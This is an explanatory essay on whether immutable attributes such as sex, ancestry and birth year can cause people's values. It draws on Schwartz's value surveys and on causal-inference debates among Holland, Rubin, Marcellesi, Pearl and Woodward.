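# Can immutable demographic attributes cause a person's values?

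## What it would mean for an attribute to cause a value

Social scientists who study values ask people in surveys what they treat as important or right, then compare the answers across groups. The answers differ on average between men and women, between older and younger people, and between ethnic groups. Attributes are the properties used to group people, such as sex, birth year, ethnicity and education. An attribute is immutable if it is fixed at or before birth and the person cannot change it afterwards. Statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether an immutable attribute can cause anything, including a person's values, and the disagreement is as much about what "cause" means as about data.

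One finding will serve as the example throughout. *Sex differences in value priorities* (Schwartz and Rubel, 2005) pooled 127 samples from 70 countries, with 77,528 people, and compared how men and women rated ten values as guiding principles in their lives. Men gave more importance to power, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and self-direction, while women gave more to benevolence, universalism and, less consistently, security. The sexes did not differ on tradition and conformity. The differences were small, with a median d of 0.15 and a maximum of 0.32, for power.

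The statistic d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their average. In a group of Israeli students who rated power on a six-point scale, the standard deviation was 1.12, so a d of 0.32 would be a little over a third of a point. If the ratings of each sex follow a bell curve with the same spread, about 63 percent of men rate power higher than the average woman does, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference, and a randomly chosen man gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen woman about 59 times in 100. In two groups of equal size, sex would account for roughly 2.5 percent of the variance in power ratings. Schwartz and Rubel found that sex typically explained less than age did and much less than culture.

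This is an association, meaning that two recorded variables go together in a population. An association has no direction. "Men rate power higher" and "people who rate power higher are more often men" describe the same numbers, and both would be true whatever had produced them. The association also varies between populations. Every sex difference varied with culture, and *Value priorities and gender* reports that in an Israeli national sample, gender had no main effect on any of the ten values, while age, education and ethnicity all had substantial ones. ("Main effect" is a statistical term for a difference in averages and does not imply causation.) If sex does affect how much people care about power, the size of that effect probably varies too.

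### What the surveys record

The ten values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He defines power as status and control over people and resources, benevolence as concern for the people one deals with often, and universalism as concern for everyone and for nature. The values compete, so what matters is how important each one is relative to the others. Someone who pursues power, for example, will often have to neglect universalism.

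Schwartz measures values with two questionnaires. In the older one, respondents rate the importance of 56 items, such as "social justice" or "wealth", as guiding principles in their lives. In the newer one, they read short portraits of people, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and mark how much each person is like them.

The World Values Survey, the other main source of such data, uses plainer questions. Interviewers ask respondents how important family, friends, leisure time, politics, work and religion are in their lives, and have them choose up to five qualities, from a list of eleven, that children should learn at home. The seventh wave covered 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories, according to the documentation in GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. An eighth wave began in January 2024, and the organisers planned to cover more than 80 countries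 (World Values Survey, 2025). Each wave draws a new sample, so the data can't show how one person's values change.

People's answers to a survey about their values may not reflect the values they hold. Schwartz concedes that self-reports might be largely lip service, but offers two kinds of evidence against this. Ratings correlate with behaviour, including voting, choice of university subject and consumer purchases. Studies in Finland and Israel also found that wanting to present themselves well did not lead people to rate values as more important. This is good evidence that the ratings carry information, but weaker evidence that men and women with the same values would give the same ratings, which a comparison of the sexes also requires.

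Survey answers can misrepresent a person's values in other ways. Some people call nearly everything highly important, so Schwartz corrects each score for the respondent's own average. When Israeli students answered both of his questionnaires, the two measures of power correlated at 0.60 and the two measures of conformity at only 0.44. Schwartz also cites a study of a well-known four-item scale in which replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many respondents counted as materialists. Interviewers for the World Values Survey note whether other people were close enough to follow the conversation, presumably because a person may answer differently in earshot of a spouse than alone.

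Sex could affect how people answer a question about a value without affecting the value itself. If men found it easier than women to admit that they want status, the gap in power ratings could appear even if men and women wanted status equally.

### Which attributes could have been otherwise

Birth year and ancestry are clearly immutable. Age changes every year, but nobody can set it. Education, place of residence, marital status and religion change during a person's life, by their own decision or someone else's. Governments deliberately change some of these when they raise the school-leaving age or build universities.

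Survey data blur these distinctions. Interviewers for the World Values Survey ask for a person's year of birth and calculate age from it, so within a single year of fieldwork the two give the same information. If a woman born in 1950 and interviewed in 2018, at age 67 or 68, values tradition more than her granddaughter does, we cannot tell from her answers alone whether the difference comes from her generation or her age.

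Sex and race are disputed cases because the words can refer to different things. If sex means the chromosomes a person has from conception, it is immutable. If it means a legal category, a set of bodily traits, or the way other people treat someone, then at least part of it can change. The World Values Survey does not specify which meaning it uses. Its instruction for the seventh wave is to code the respondent's sex by observation and not to ask, so where an interviewer was present, the data record the interviewer's judgement. In the questionnaire of the World Values Survey (2012), interviewers also coded ethnic group by observation, using a list that each country team was to modify for its own society. People with the same ancestry may well therefore be coded differently in different countries.

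Schwartz names two main sources of differences in values. One is needs and inborn temperament, and the other is social experience, including the experiences that people share because of their education, age, gender or occupation. A claim that sex influences how much people value power could therefore be about biological differences, or about how parents, teachers and employers treat girls and boys. A single column in a dataset marked "male" or "female" stands for both.

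### Potential outcomes

Statisticians usually define an effect in a way that goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and, in its modern form, to Donald Rubin in the 1970s. The definition is easiest to see with an attribute that people can change, such as a university degree. Each person has two potential outcomes: Y₁, the power rating she would give if she had a degree, and Y₀, the rating she would give if she had none. The individual effect of the degree is Y₁ − Y₀, and the average effect is the mean of these differences over a population. Holland (1986) stresses in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that an effect is always relative to an alternative, so a degree has an effect only compared with, say, leaving after school or doing an apprenticeship.

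The ratings below are invented.

| Person | Y₁ (with degree) | Y₀ (without) | Effect | Has a degree? | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | +3 | yes | 6 |
| B | 5 | 3 | +2 | no | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 | no | 4 |
| D | 3 | 4 | −1 | no | 4 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 0 | yes | 4 |

The average effect is +0.8, although the degree raises the ratings of only two of the five people and lowers the rating of one. A researcher can't see the columns used to calculate this average. She sees only the last two, where graduates average 5 and the others about 3.7, a difference of 1.3. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same person, so nobody can observe an individual effect. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

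Measuring the same person before and after a change does not isolate the effect of that change. A student might rate the importance of power before university and again afterwards, but she would also be four years older, and how she would have rated it without a degree remains unknown. Nobody can be measured before having a birth year or ancestry, so even this comparison is impossible for those attributes.

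The average effect can still be estimated because it equals the average of Y₁ minus the average of Y₀, and different people can supply the two averages. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how people come to be in each group. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) simulates 500 patients and a treatment with a harmful average effect of about −0.5. A perfect doctor, who knows the treatment's effect on each patient, treats only those it will not harm. The treated patients then do better than the untreated by 2.17 on average. If the doctor instead assigns treatment by coin toss, the difference is −0.55, close to the true effect. University attendance is not assigned by coin toss, and some students may go because they already care about status.

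The notation also depends on two assumptions that Ding spells out. First, each level of the cause must be one well-defined condition, or its versions must at least have the same results. It is doubtful that even "a degree" meets this requirement, because a degree in theology and one in finance may affect a person's interest in money differently. Second, one person's outcome must not depend on another person's treatment. This is doubtful for values, since people pick them up from spouses and classmates.

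Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, rejects the framework and considers the Fundamental Problem an artefact of unnecessarily complicated notation. The disagreement is mostly about individual effects. Comparing average outcomes under one condition with those under the other makes sense on either view.

The same definition can be applied to sex instead of a degree. Y₁ is then the rating a respondent would give as a man, and Y₀ is the rating the same respondent would give as a woman. One of these ratings is missing for each of the 77,528 people in Schwartz and Rubel's samples, but the same problem arises with a degree. Sex is harder because we know roughly what would have to happen for a person without a degree to have one, and it is less clear what would have to happen for a respondent to be of the other sex.

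### Causal graphs

Potential outcomes become clumsy when there are several variables, so many researchers then draw a causal graph, a method that owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each variable is a point, an arrow from one point to another means that the first directly influences the second, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, and usually a stronger one than including it. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, remarks that anyone can think of a reason why a link might exist, and that the difficult part is convincing an audience that one does not.

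Pearl's do-operator distinguishes observing a variable from setting it. P(power | degree) is the distribution of power ratings among people who have a degree. P(power | do(degree)) is the distribution that would result if someone gave everybody a degree. On the graph, "do" means erasing every arrow that leads into the degree and leaving the rest unchanged, because the usual causes of having a degree no longer determine who has one.

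Seeing and setting come apart when there is a confounder, a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome. Parental wealth may help a child to a degree and, by another route, teach the child to care about money. Sex may be a confounder as well, if it influences both schooling and the importance of power. When researchers have recorded all the confounders, call them W, they can compare graduates with non-graduates within each level of W and then average over the population:

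P(power | do(degree)) = Σ P(power | degree, W = w) × P(W = w)

The correction can be large. In job training programme data that Ding reanalyses, trainees earned about 8,500 dollars less than the comparison group, but about 1,070 dollars more after adjustment for every recorded background variable. The formula does not correct for unrecorded confounders.

Studies of sex and values already face confounding at the level of countries. Schwartz and Rubel-Lifschitz (2009), in *Cross-National Variation in the Size of Sex Differences in Values*, argued that gender equality lets both sexes pursue more freely what they inherently care about. Consistent with this, according to *Are Dimensions of Gender Inequality Uniformly Associated With Human Values?*, they found larger sex differences in more equal countries for power, achievement, stimulation, benevolence and universalism. But the review *Linking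 gender differences with gender equality* cites later work in which the gap in benevolence narrowed over time for reasons unconnected with gender equality. Something else about these countries may cause both the equality and the gaps.

Confounders are harder to find for an individual's sex than for education. Anything that influenced sex at conception would have to start before then, and chance mostly determines the outcome. Sex is an easier case than education only in this respect.

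Education comes after sex in the causal order, whereas parental wealth comes before education. If girls and boys in some country get different amounts of schooling, and schooling changes how much people care about power, then education is a mediator, a variable through which sex affects the value. The total effect of sex is its effect through every path, including schooling. A direct effect leaves out the paths through the mediators that the researcher has named. Suppose, with invented numbers and effects that add up, that being male reduces schooling by half a year, that each year of schooling lowers the power rating by 0.1, and that being male raises the rating by 0.31 through everything else. The path through schooling contributes 0.05, so the total effect is 0.36. The 0.31 is direct only in the sense that it bypasses schooling, and it may run through upbringing, hormones, jobs or anything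 else that the graph leaves out.

Figures on graduate admission at Berkeley, which Ding reprints, show why the distinction between total and direct effects matters. In the six largest departments together, 45 percent of male applicants and 30 percent of female applicants were admitted. Within departments the gap was small or absent, and in one it was reversed, with 82 percent of women and 62 percent of men admitted. Applicants have a sex before they choose a department, so the department is a mediator. The overall gap therefore bears on the total effect of sex and the gaps within departments on its direct effect, and neither figure is a corrected version of the other.

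Comparing people with the same education can also mislead, because education may be a collider, a variable with two or more causes. Comparing people who are alike on a collider creates associations between its causes. Suppose that half of all men and half of all women are ambitious. Among men, 60 percent of the ambitious and 40 percent of the others get a degree. Among women, who face more obstacles, the figures are 40 and 10 percent. As a result, 60 percent of male graduates are ambitious, compared with 80 percent of female graduates. If ambition also makes people care about power, this difference will raise female graduates' ratings of power relative to male graduates' ratings. The comparison will then understate, or even reverse, any direct effect of sex that makes men value power more.

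Survey researchers routinely compare the answers of two groups that differ in one recorded attribute and match on the others. The difference in their answers is a matched contrast. If the attribute is sex, this contrast would equal the direct effect of sex in some causal graphs but would not equal any causal effect in others.

### Meaning, evidence and need

People arguing about whether sex causes differences in values tend to conflate three questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

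One question is whether the causal claim means anything. On the definition above, "Being male raises the importance of power" implies that there is some rating a particular woman would have given power if she had been a man. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference*, a guide for researchers who run field experiments, discusses the claim that Peter got a job because he is a man. Assessing that claim requires considering Peter as other than a man, which changes Peter himself as well as his situation. The difficulty is, if anything, worse with values than with jobs, because Peter's values are a good part of who he is, whereas a job offer is something that happens to him. Those who accept the slogan "no causation without manipulation" conclude that there is no rating the woman would have given as a man.

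Even if the claim is meaningful, the surveys carried out so far may be unable to establish it. Researchers would first have to name the estimand, the exact quantity the study sets out to estimate. This means specifying which sense of "sex" they mean, whether the effect is on the value or on the answer, and whether it is total or direct. They would then have to argue that the d of 0.32 measures this quantity.

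Whether someone needs the causal claim depends on what they are trying to do. A pollster who wants to predict how men and women will answer next year can use the association. A ministry that wants to know how longer schooling would affect people's values needs to estimate the effect of schooling, which is not an immutable attribute. An evolutionary psychologist and a sociologist who disagree about the source of the gap in power ratings do seem to need a causal claim about sex, or about something close to it. The case is less clear for researchers who train language models to reproduce the "attribute effects" they compute from surveys, because a model that should answer as a population answers may need only the association.

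## The argument that immutable attributes cannot be causes

In his 1986 paper, Holland held that something can be a cause only if it could in principle be a treatment in an experiment. He and Donald Rubin summarized this as "no causation without manipulation". The experiment can be unethical or impractical, as long as each person could have been in either condition. A student who had one kind of schooling could have had another, so on this view schooling can be a cause of her test score, but her race and gender cannot.

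Holland compares three explanations of a woman's good exam result. "Because her teacher coached her" is causal, since it implies that she would have done worse without the coaching. "Because she studied" is doubtful, since studying is voluntary, and preventing her from studying differs from her choosing not to. "Because she is a woman" is not causal. Holland argues that she could not become a man and remain the same unit (the person or thing under study), so the explanation can mean only that women did better on the exam than men. By the same reasoning, we can say that men rate power higher than women do, but not that being male caused any man to do so.

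Holland quotes the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who put Holland's point more strongly, calling it "epistemological nonsense" to say that one trait of an individual causes another. Kempthorne's claim would rule out much more than effects of sex. If religious faith is a trait, nobody could say that a woman's faith makes her value tradition.

Holland also puts the argument in notation. An attribute has one value for each person, a or b. The outcome under a exists only for people who have a, and the outcome under b only for people who have b, so the difference between them is undefined for everyone. But each person also either has a degree or lacks one, and Holland does not conclude that degrees have no effects. He assumes that a person's degree could have been different and that the attribute could not, and the notation expresses this assumption without justifying it.

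Race still has a role in causal studies on this view. In *Causation and Race*, Holland (2003) described causes as experiences that people undergo, in contrast to attributes that they possess, and argued that race is useful for showing how the effects of real treatments differ between groups, which statisticians call an interaction. His example is a set of tests designed to alter the scores of Black and White test takers, apparently those from *Test Construction Manipulating Score Differences Between Black and White Examinees* (Hackett, Holland and colleagues, 1987). In that experiment, the researchers built some test forms to make the gap in average scores as large as possible and others to make it as small as possible, then gave them to random samples of examinees alongside ordinary forms. The test form is the treatment, and comparing its effects by race shows which group's scores change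 more.

A study of values could follow the same pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of compulsory civic service lowers the rating men give to power as a value by 0.4 and the rating women give it by 0.1. Holland would count the service as the cause and sex as a label for the groups in which its effects differ.

Rubin's position is less absolute. In *Causality*, Imbens and Rubin tie every causal claim to an action. They call the sentence "she has long hair because she is a girl" ill-formulated because it names no action that would have made her a boy. Surgery or hormone treatment could be that action, but the effect would probably depend on which was used and at what age. If race means skin colour alone, they suggest, the action might be a pill that changes skin colour. No such pill exists, but heart transplants did not exist two hundred years ago either. They also regard clarity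 as a matter of degree. Even "she got a good job because she went to college" is a little unclear, since she might otherwise have joined the army or an artists' colony.

Holland would therefore reject the question "Does sex affect how much people value power?", while Imbens and Rubin would ask for a more specific question.

### From necessity to "not a cause"

The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi thinks the argument fails, but he gives the clearest statement of it. Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, reconstructs it with race as the example:

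1. Race is a necessary property of a person, meaning one that the person could not have lacked.
2. So a person of one race could not have been of another.
3. So no statement of the form "had this person been of another race, such and such would have happened" can be non-vacuously true.
4. So the individual effect of race is undefined.
5. Every cause has a defined individual effect.

Therefore race is not a cause.

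On the usual account in philosophical logic, a conditional that starts from an impossibility is vacuously true, meaning that it is true whatever follows. If a particular woman could not have been a man, then "had she been a man, she would have valued power more" and "had she been a man, she would have valued power less" are both true. We therefore can't use either to decide which rating to record as her potential outcome. Without that rating, the difference for her is undefined, and so is the average over a population of such people.

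Some philosophers deny that all such conditionals are empty. "If nine were even, it would be divisible by two" seems true in a way that "if nine were even, it would be divisible by seven" does not. The definition of "even" settles the first example, but nothing comparable settles questions about values, such as how highly an impossible person would rate power. Marcellesi accepts this step of the argument but disputes the claims that race is a necessary property and that every cause has a defined individual effect.

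### Could the person have been otherwise?

According to Marcellesi, the only support Holland and Rubin offer for the claim that a person's race could not have been different is that race could not be a treatment in an experiment. He objects that a state of affairs can be possible even if no experiment could bring it about. For example, a volcano that erupted might not have erupted, and this seems true even if no one could have stopped it. He proposes a more accurate slogan, "no causation without counterfactual states".

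The sociologist Felix Elwert also prefers this weaker test, which requires only that we can coherently conceive of a world in which the supposed cause is different. In *Causation and Manipulation III*, he complains that some population scientists cite Holland to deny that marriage and divorce can be causes, merely because no experimenter controls them. He is less sure that gender passes even the weaker test, because it is hard to imagine changing a person's gender while everything else stays the same.

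Holland's argument also conflates immutable attributes, which a person could not lose, with necessary ones, which she could not have lacked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* draws this distinction. An attribute can be immutable without being necessary. For example, a person who spent Christmas 2007 in Tennessee will always have done so, but she might have gone elsewhere. Similarly, a woman born just after midnight on 1 January 1951 can never change her birth year, but she would have been born in 1950 if the labour had been slightly quicker.

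Marcellesi also objects that an experiment on race may be possible. Suppose a person's race depends on some combination of biological factors and environmental ones, including social and cultural factors. Thirty days after conception, an experimenter could randomly assign both kinds of factor to embryos, using genetic engineering to change the biological factors and swapping embryos between mothers to change the environmental ones. The experiment would be immoral and is beyond present technology, but neither obstacle rules it out on Holland's view. It involves no contradiction and does not seem to break any law of nature.

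In a footnote, Marcellesi concedes that the experiment does not work if race is partly a matter of genealogy. An embryo already has its biological parents by day thirty, and later engineering cannot change them. If race is defined by descent, the experimenter has randomly assigned something other than race. Marcellesi doubts that economists and epidemiologists should use a concept of race on which biology and environment do not determine a person's race. His doubt has some force for surveys in which interviewers code ethnic group by looking at the respondent, since the experiment could change what they see, but it has none for ancestry itself.

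### Ancestry, sex and birth year

The best defence of the necessity premise comes from outside statistics. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a thing's origin is essential to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Origin Essentialism*, he argued, for example, that a wooden table could not have come from a completely different block of wood, and that Queen Elizabeth could not have come from a "totally different sperm and egg".

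Someone could have made a second table from a different block and stood it beside the first. The two tables would be distinct, and two distinct things could not have been the same thing. So if someone had made only the second table, it would still not have been the first. Likewise, a child of different parents could have lived alongside the Queen, so that child would have been someone else even if the Queen had never existed.

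The argument assumes that any table made from the second block to the same plan would have to be that very table. In one counterexample, a carpenter replaces a table's wood piece by piece over the years, then builds another table from the discarded wood to the original plan. Both tables had the same original material and the same plan, but they are different tables. Philosophers have repaired the assumption, for instance by making the order in which the tables appear essential to them, but the repairs are no more intuitive than the claim they are supposed to support. Robertson (1998) says she does not share the intuition that origin is essential. The familiar thought "if my parents had never met, I would not exist" does not prove that origin is essential either, because it concerns what would have happened and leaves open what could have happened.

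If Kripke is right, ancestry is a necessary property, and the question of what a particular woman would have valued with different biological parents has no answer. Sex is different, because a child's chromosomal sex normally depends on whether the sperm carries an X or a Y chromosome. Replacing that chromosome would leave the egg and the sperm's other 22 chromosomes unchanged, so the child's origin would be mostly the same. Kripke's view seems to allow such small differences, although it is hard to say how many of them add up to a different person. A change later in development would not affect the woman's origin at all. Some people with an X and a Y chromosome develop female bodies because a single gene does not work, so bodily sex can differ from what the chromosomes usually produce without any change of parents.

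Birth year is a less clear case than ancestry. The philosopher Derek Parfit claimed that none of us could in fact have been conceived much earlier or later than we were, since a month's difference would have meant a different sperm and egg. Belshaw (2007), in *My Beginnings*, replies that clinics can freeze sperm, eggs and embryos. The same embryo could become a child born in 2050 or in 2150. When a clinic chooses the year in which to transfer a frozen embryo, it more or less sets the birth year of any resulting child, who can never change it.

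Belshaw nevertheless believes that nobody could have been born at a very different time. He thinks psychology matters to who someone is, and that even the same embryo would become a different person if brought up in another century.

### What "could be manipulated" means

Marcellesi objects that Holland never explains what makes an experiment possible. Philosophers distinguish several kinds of possibility, which on a common view run from broadest to narrowest. A change is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, and metaphysically possible if the thing really could have been that way. It is physically possible if it is also compatible with the laws of nature, and practically possible if people can bring it about now. The senses in which an attribute could be changed differ from one attribute to another.

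| Change | Logically possible? | Metaphysically possible? | Physically possible? | Practically possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two more years of school | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Birth five years later, from the same embryo | yes | yes, if the embryo settles who is born | yes, on the same condition | yes, if the embryo is frozen |
| Male instead of female sex chromosomes at conception | yes | probably | probably | no |
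| Different biological parents | yes | no, if Kripke is right | no, if Kripke is right | no |

None of these readings produces Holland's own list of what can and cannot be a cause. If logical possibility is enough, every attribute in the table can be a cause. Requiring practical possibility rules out sex and ancestry, but it also rules out the unethical and unworkable experiments that Holland expressly allows, and it still lets the birth year of a child from a frozen embryo be a cause. Metaphysical possibility comes closest to his remark about no longer being the same unit, but it clearly rules out only ancestry, and only if we accept a disputed thesis about origins.

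### Does every cause have a defined effect?

Holland also rejects the hypothesis that a pupil's achievement in primary school affects their choice of secondary school, even though achievement is not immutable. He says the hypothesis confuses attributes with causes, because he finds it difficult to conceive of achievement as a treatment. Marcellesi points out that achievement does affect the choice, for example by determining which schools will admit the pupil. If Holland is right that achievement has no defined individual effect, then some causes lack one, and the last premise of the argument is false.

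A defender could answer that achievement has a defined individual effect, since a pupil who did well could have done badly and then had a different set of schools to choose from. But Holland classed achievement as an attribute, so this answer keeps the premise and gives up his way of sorting causes from attributes, and the argument about race loses support either way.

Holland could also make a narrower claim. He writes that achievement cannot be a cause "in the sense used in this article", and he admits that other senses exist. On this reading, the last premise is a definition, and the conclusion is only that race does not fit one statistical framework. Most people take the motto to mean much more than that, and other accounts of causation, including Pearl's, do not require that a feasible experiment exist for something to be a cause.

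Marcellesi also uses an example of discrimination to argue that race can be a cause. In an imaginary society with two races and one employer, members of race A earn 30 percent less than members of race B in equivalent jobs, although the workers are alike in every other respect that could affect wages. The obvious explanation is that a worker earns less because she is an A and the employer thinks that As' work is worth less. Greiner and Rubin would replace her race in this explanation with the employer's perception of it. Marcellesi asks what produces that perception. If it is her skin colour, and skin colour is not the same as race, then the employer is discriminating by skin colour, and the discrimination will miss some As and affect some Bs.

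Woodward (2026), in *Race as a Cause*, disagrees that we need race as a cause to make sense of discrimination, and thinks that claims about other variables usually better capture what people mean. Even if Marcellesi is right, his example concerns how an employer treats someone. A claim about values also requires that such treatment changes what the person cares about.

### What a woman would have valued as a man

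The sentence "had she been born a man, she would value power more", said of a particular woman, requires a man who is still her. A reasonable candidate is the person who would have grown from the same embryo if it had had a different sex chromosome from conception. If that person would still have been her, then there is a rating he would have given to power, and the sentence is true or false.

Belshaw's view of identity is a problem for this answer. He imagines that his parents had given him up at one day old to a Japanese family, and that the child grew up speaking Japanese and wrestling sumo. He concludes that he would then never have existed. Likewise, a woman might have been someone else if she had been raised as a boy. But if so, sex could have only modest effects on a person's values, because any large effect would make them a different person. The same limit would apply to adoption,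 even though adoption is an experience that an experimenter could in principle assign by lottery. It makes more sense for researchers to identify people by their bodies or embryos. Statisticians already define units to suit their purposes. Imbens and Rubin, for example, treat the same person on two different days as two units.

The unit could instead be the woman's parents, since Holland's own examples of units include households. The effect would then be the difference between how highly their child would rate power if they had a son and if they had a daughter. Both outcomes are possible for the same couple, and fertility clinics that select embryos by sex can bring about either, so this effect has a treatment by Holland's standard. Donated embryos allow a similar comparison for ancestry, because the same household could raise a child of one couple or of another. These effects don't show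 what the woman herself would have valued, but a researcher who wants to know why men and women differ on average may not need to know that.

Holland's ban is therefore too broad. It holds for a person's own ancestry if origins are essential, but not for everything she cannot change.

Rubin's demand for detail holds up much better. In a passage that appears in The Incidental Economist's *Methods (kinda)*, he asks whether "converted to a boy" means an operation at birth, massive hormone injections at puberty or cross-dressing from the age of two. These versions may have different effects, just as degrees in different subjects may. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman rates power at 3.0. She might have rated it 3.5 if she had had a Y chromosome from conception and grown up as a boy, 3.3 if her parents had raised her as a boy without changing her body, and 3.1 if she had had hormone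 treatment at puberty. The effect of "being male" on her rating would then be 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1, depending on the version.

The same ambiguity affects claims about how others treat women. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims* describes at least three experiments that the sentence "being female causes one to be discriminated against" could refer to. One changes the applicant's sex, another changes what the employer believes about it, and a third removes biased practices through law and custom. Each experiment would probably have a different result. Holland preferred the third reading.

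Researchers still apply the motto in this way. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, call it "conceptually ambiguous" to ask how a female test-taker would have done if she had been male. Their example is a basketball question from a 1980s SAT, the American college admissions test, on which boys did much better than girls. They propose asking instead how she would have done with the exposure to sport typical of boys. This question is clearer but narrower, since exposure to sport is only one of the ways boys' and girls' lives differ.

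## Accounts of causation that admit attributes as causes

Holland's rule that only a possible treatment can be a cause belongs to one of several accounts of causation. Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward define causes in ways that allow sex to be one, whether or not anyone can change it. Many epidemiologists also no longer require that anyone be able to manipulate a cause. They still ask what exactly would have been different, which is hard to answer for a claim such as "being male raises the importance of power by 0.3 points".

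### Causes as variables that others respond to

Pearl defines X as a cause of Y if Y takes its value partly in response to X. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) counts sex as a cause because hormone levels and height respond to it, and would do so even if no experimenter could ever set a person's sex. Experiments are a convenient way to discover such responses, but they don't make the responses causal. *Causal inference*, an article for epidemiologists, applies Pearl's definition to ethnicity and gender, as well as to states such as high blood pressure.

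Pearl's do-operator represents an idealised change that sets one variable and alters nothing else except what responds to it. Nobody has to be able to make such a change in practice. Pearl compares this with air pressure. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of air in it, yet we can still talk about how tyre pressure affects the ride.

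In *Causation without Manipulation*, a 2015 blog post, Pearl expects most people to agree that a woman called Mary would not have become pregnant had she been a man, even if they have no idea what else would have had to be different. They are less comfortable with "If Mary were a man, her salary would be higher", because her education and self-esteem might also have been different, and both affect pay. Pearl replies that a fully specified model has an equation for each of these variables, so it implies an answer. We can doubt whether the equations are right, but the sentence still has a meaning.

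Any change that gave Mary a male body would have prevented her pregnancy, but the effect on her values, like the effect on her salary, depends on the details of the change. How highly she would have rated power as a man probably depends on how her parents would have raised a son, what work he would have found and how people would have treated him. A model with equations for all of this would give an answer, but nobody has such a model. Rubin asks which action would have made her a man and Pearl asks for the equations, but in practice a researcher needs much the same information to answer either of them.

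Pearl also argues that idealised effects are worth knowing because they are stable. Governments cannot simply stop people smoking, but they can restrict cigarette advertising. The effect of advertising on cancer depends on how easily advertisements sway people, which varies between societies. But the effect of smoking on cancer is biological, so researchers can apply estimates of it from one country to another and use them to assess many different policies. This argument works less well for sex and values. Schwartz and Rubel found that every sex difference in values varied with culture, so an effect of sex on values, if there is one, is unlikely to be as stable as the effect of smoking on cancer.

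### Interventions that nobody carries out

Woodward ties causation to manipulation but does not require a human manipulator. On his account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is a process that overrides X's usual causes to set its value, affects Y only through X, and is unrelated to the other causes of Y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, such a process "has no essential connection with human action". Either an experimenter's coin toss or an accident of nature can start one.

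For sex, conception is close to such an accident, because chance mostly determines a child's sex, whatever the parents' wealth, religion or values. Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020), in *Causal Diagrams*, therefore write that sex is randomised at conception. They say that if we accept that sex has effects, we can estimate its total effect on a health outcome by comparing males with females. They note as a small exception that environmental conditions may slightly shift the sex ratio of newborns.

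By the same reasoning, the unadjusted gap in power ratings would estimate the total effect of chromosomal sex on survey answers, as long as the survey reached men and women equally well. The reasoning does not apply to ethnicity, because children are not randomly assigned to parents.

Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour argued on philosophical grounds that race and sex are causes in *Race and Sex Are Causes*, a 2014 commentary responding to work by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and his co-authors. They rejected the inference that an attribute is not a cause if nobody can manipulate it. Glymour and Spiegelman (2017), in *Evaluating public health interventions*, similarly regard sex and race as important determinants of health, and their overall effects as a natural place to start before looking for the biological and social pathways. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*,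 sort the causes that epidemiologists study into events, states that can change and states that cannot. Birth year would be a state that cannot change. They add that the evidence needed to establish a cause may differ between these types.

On Woodward's account, too, a sentence about sex can refer to several different experiments. In *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward (2023) considers this a strength of the theory because it prompts people to say which claim they mean.

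### Whether there is an effect, and how large it is

Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, think much of this dispute comes from confusing two kinds of statement. The first has the form "exposure E is a cause of disease D". The second gives the size of the effect, as in "the effect of E on D, comparing level 1 with level 0, is a risk ratio of 1.2", meaning that E raises the risk by a fifth. Philosophers mostly discuss the first kind, while epidemiologists mostly need the second. Daniel and her co-authors say it would be "very strange" to deny that sex or race can be E in the first kind of statement, but that using them in the second requires care.

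The first kind of statement is easy to accept partly because it is so weak. Suzuki and colleagues define one variable as affecting another in a population if changing the first would change the second for at least one individual. "Sex affects the importance of power" is then true if even one person would have given a different rating if their sex had been different, and it would be surprising if that were false. The statement could be true even in the Israeli national sample, where gender had no main effect, because increases for some people could cancel out decreases for others. For the same reason, we can't infer from it how large the effect is, or even whether men or women would value power more as a result.

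A counterfactual claim with a number in it needs much more detail. Daniel and colleagues consider the claim that a group of white people would have had a 20 percent lower risk of a disease "had they been Afro-Caribbean". This leaves open whether they would have been Afro-Caribbean from conception, whether their genes would be a random draw from those of Afro-Caribbean people, and whether they would have grown up in their own families or in similar Afro-Caribbean ones. It also leaves open what would count as similar. Unless readers assume roughly the same answers, they have no shared idea of what the 20 percent measures. The same questions apply to the claim "had these women been men, they would have rated power 0.3 points higher".

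None of this requires the change to be feasible. Daniel and her co-authors write that "sufficient specificity is the ideal, and not feasibility", unless the study is meant to guide a policy decision soon. One of their examples is a study that estimated how many intensive care patients would have died if none had caught an infection in hospital. No known measure would prevent every infection, but the estimate still gives an idea of how harmful the infections are.

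### The consistency condition

Researchers who estimate the size of an effect rely on an assumption called consistency:

If Aⱼ = a, then Yⱼ(a) = Yⱼ

Here Aⱼ is person j's actual attribute, Yⱼ is her actual rating, and Yⱼ(a) is her potential outcome under a. For a woman, the condition requires that setting her sex to female would have left her rating unchanged. Without this condition, we could not infer from women's survey answers what anyone would answer "as a woman".

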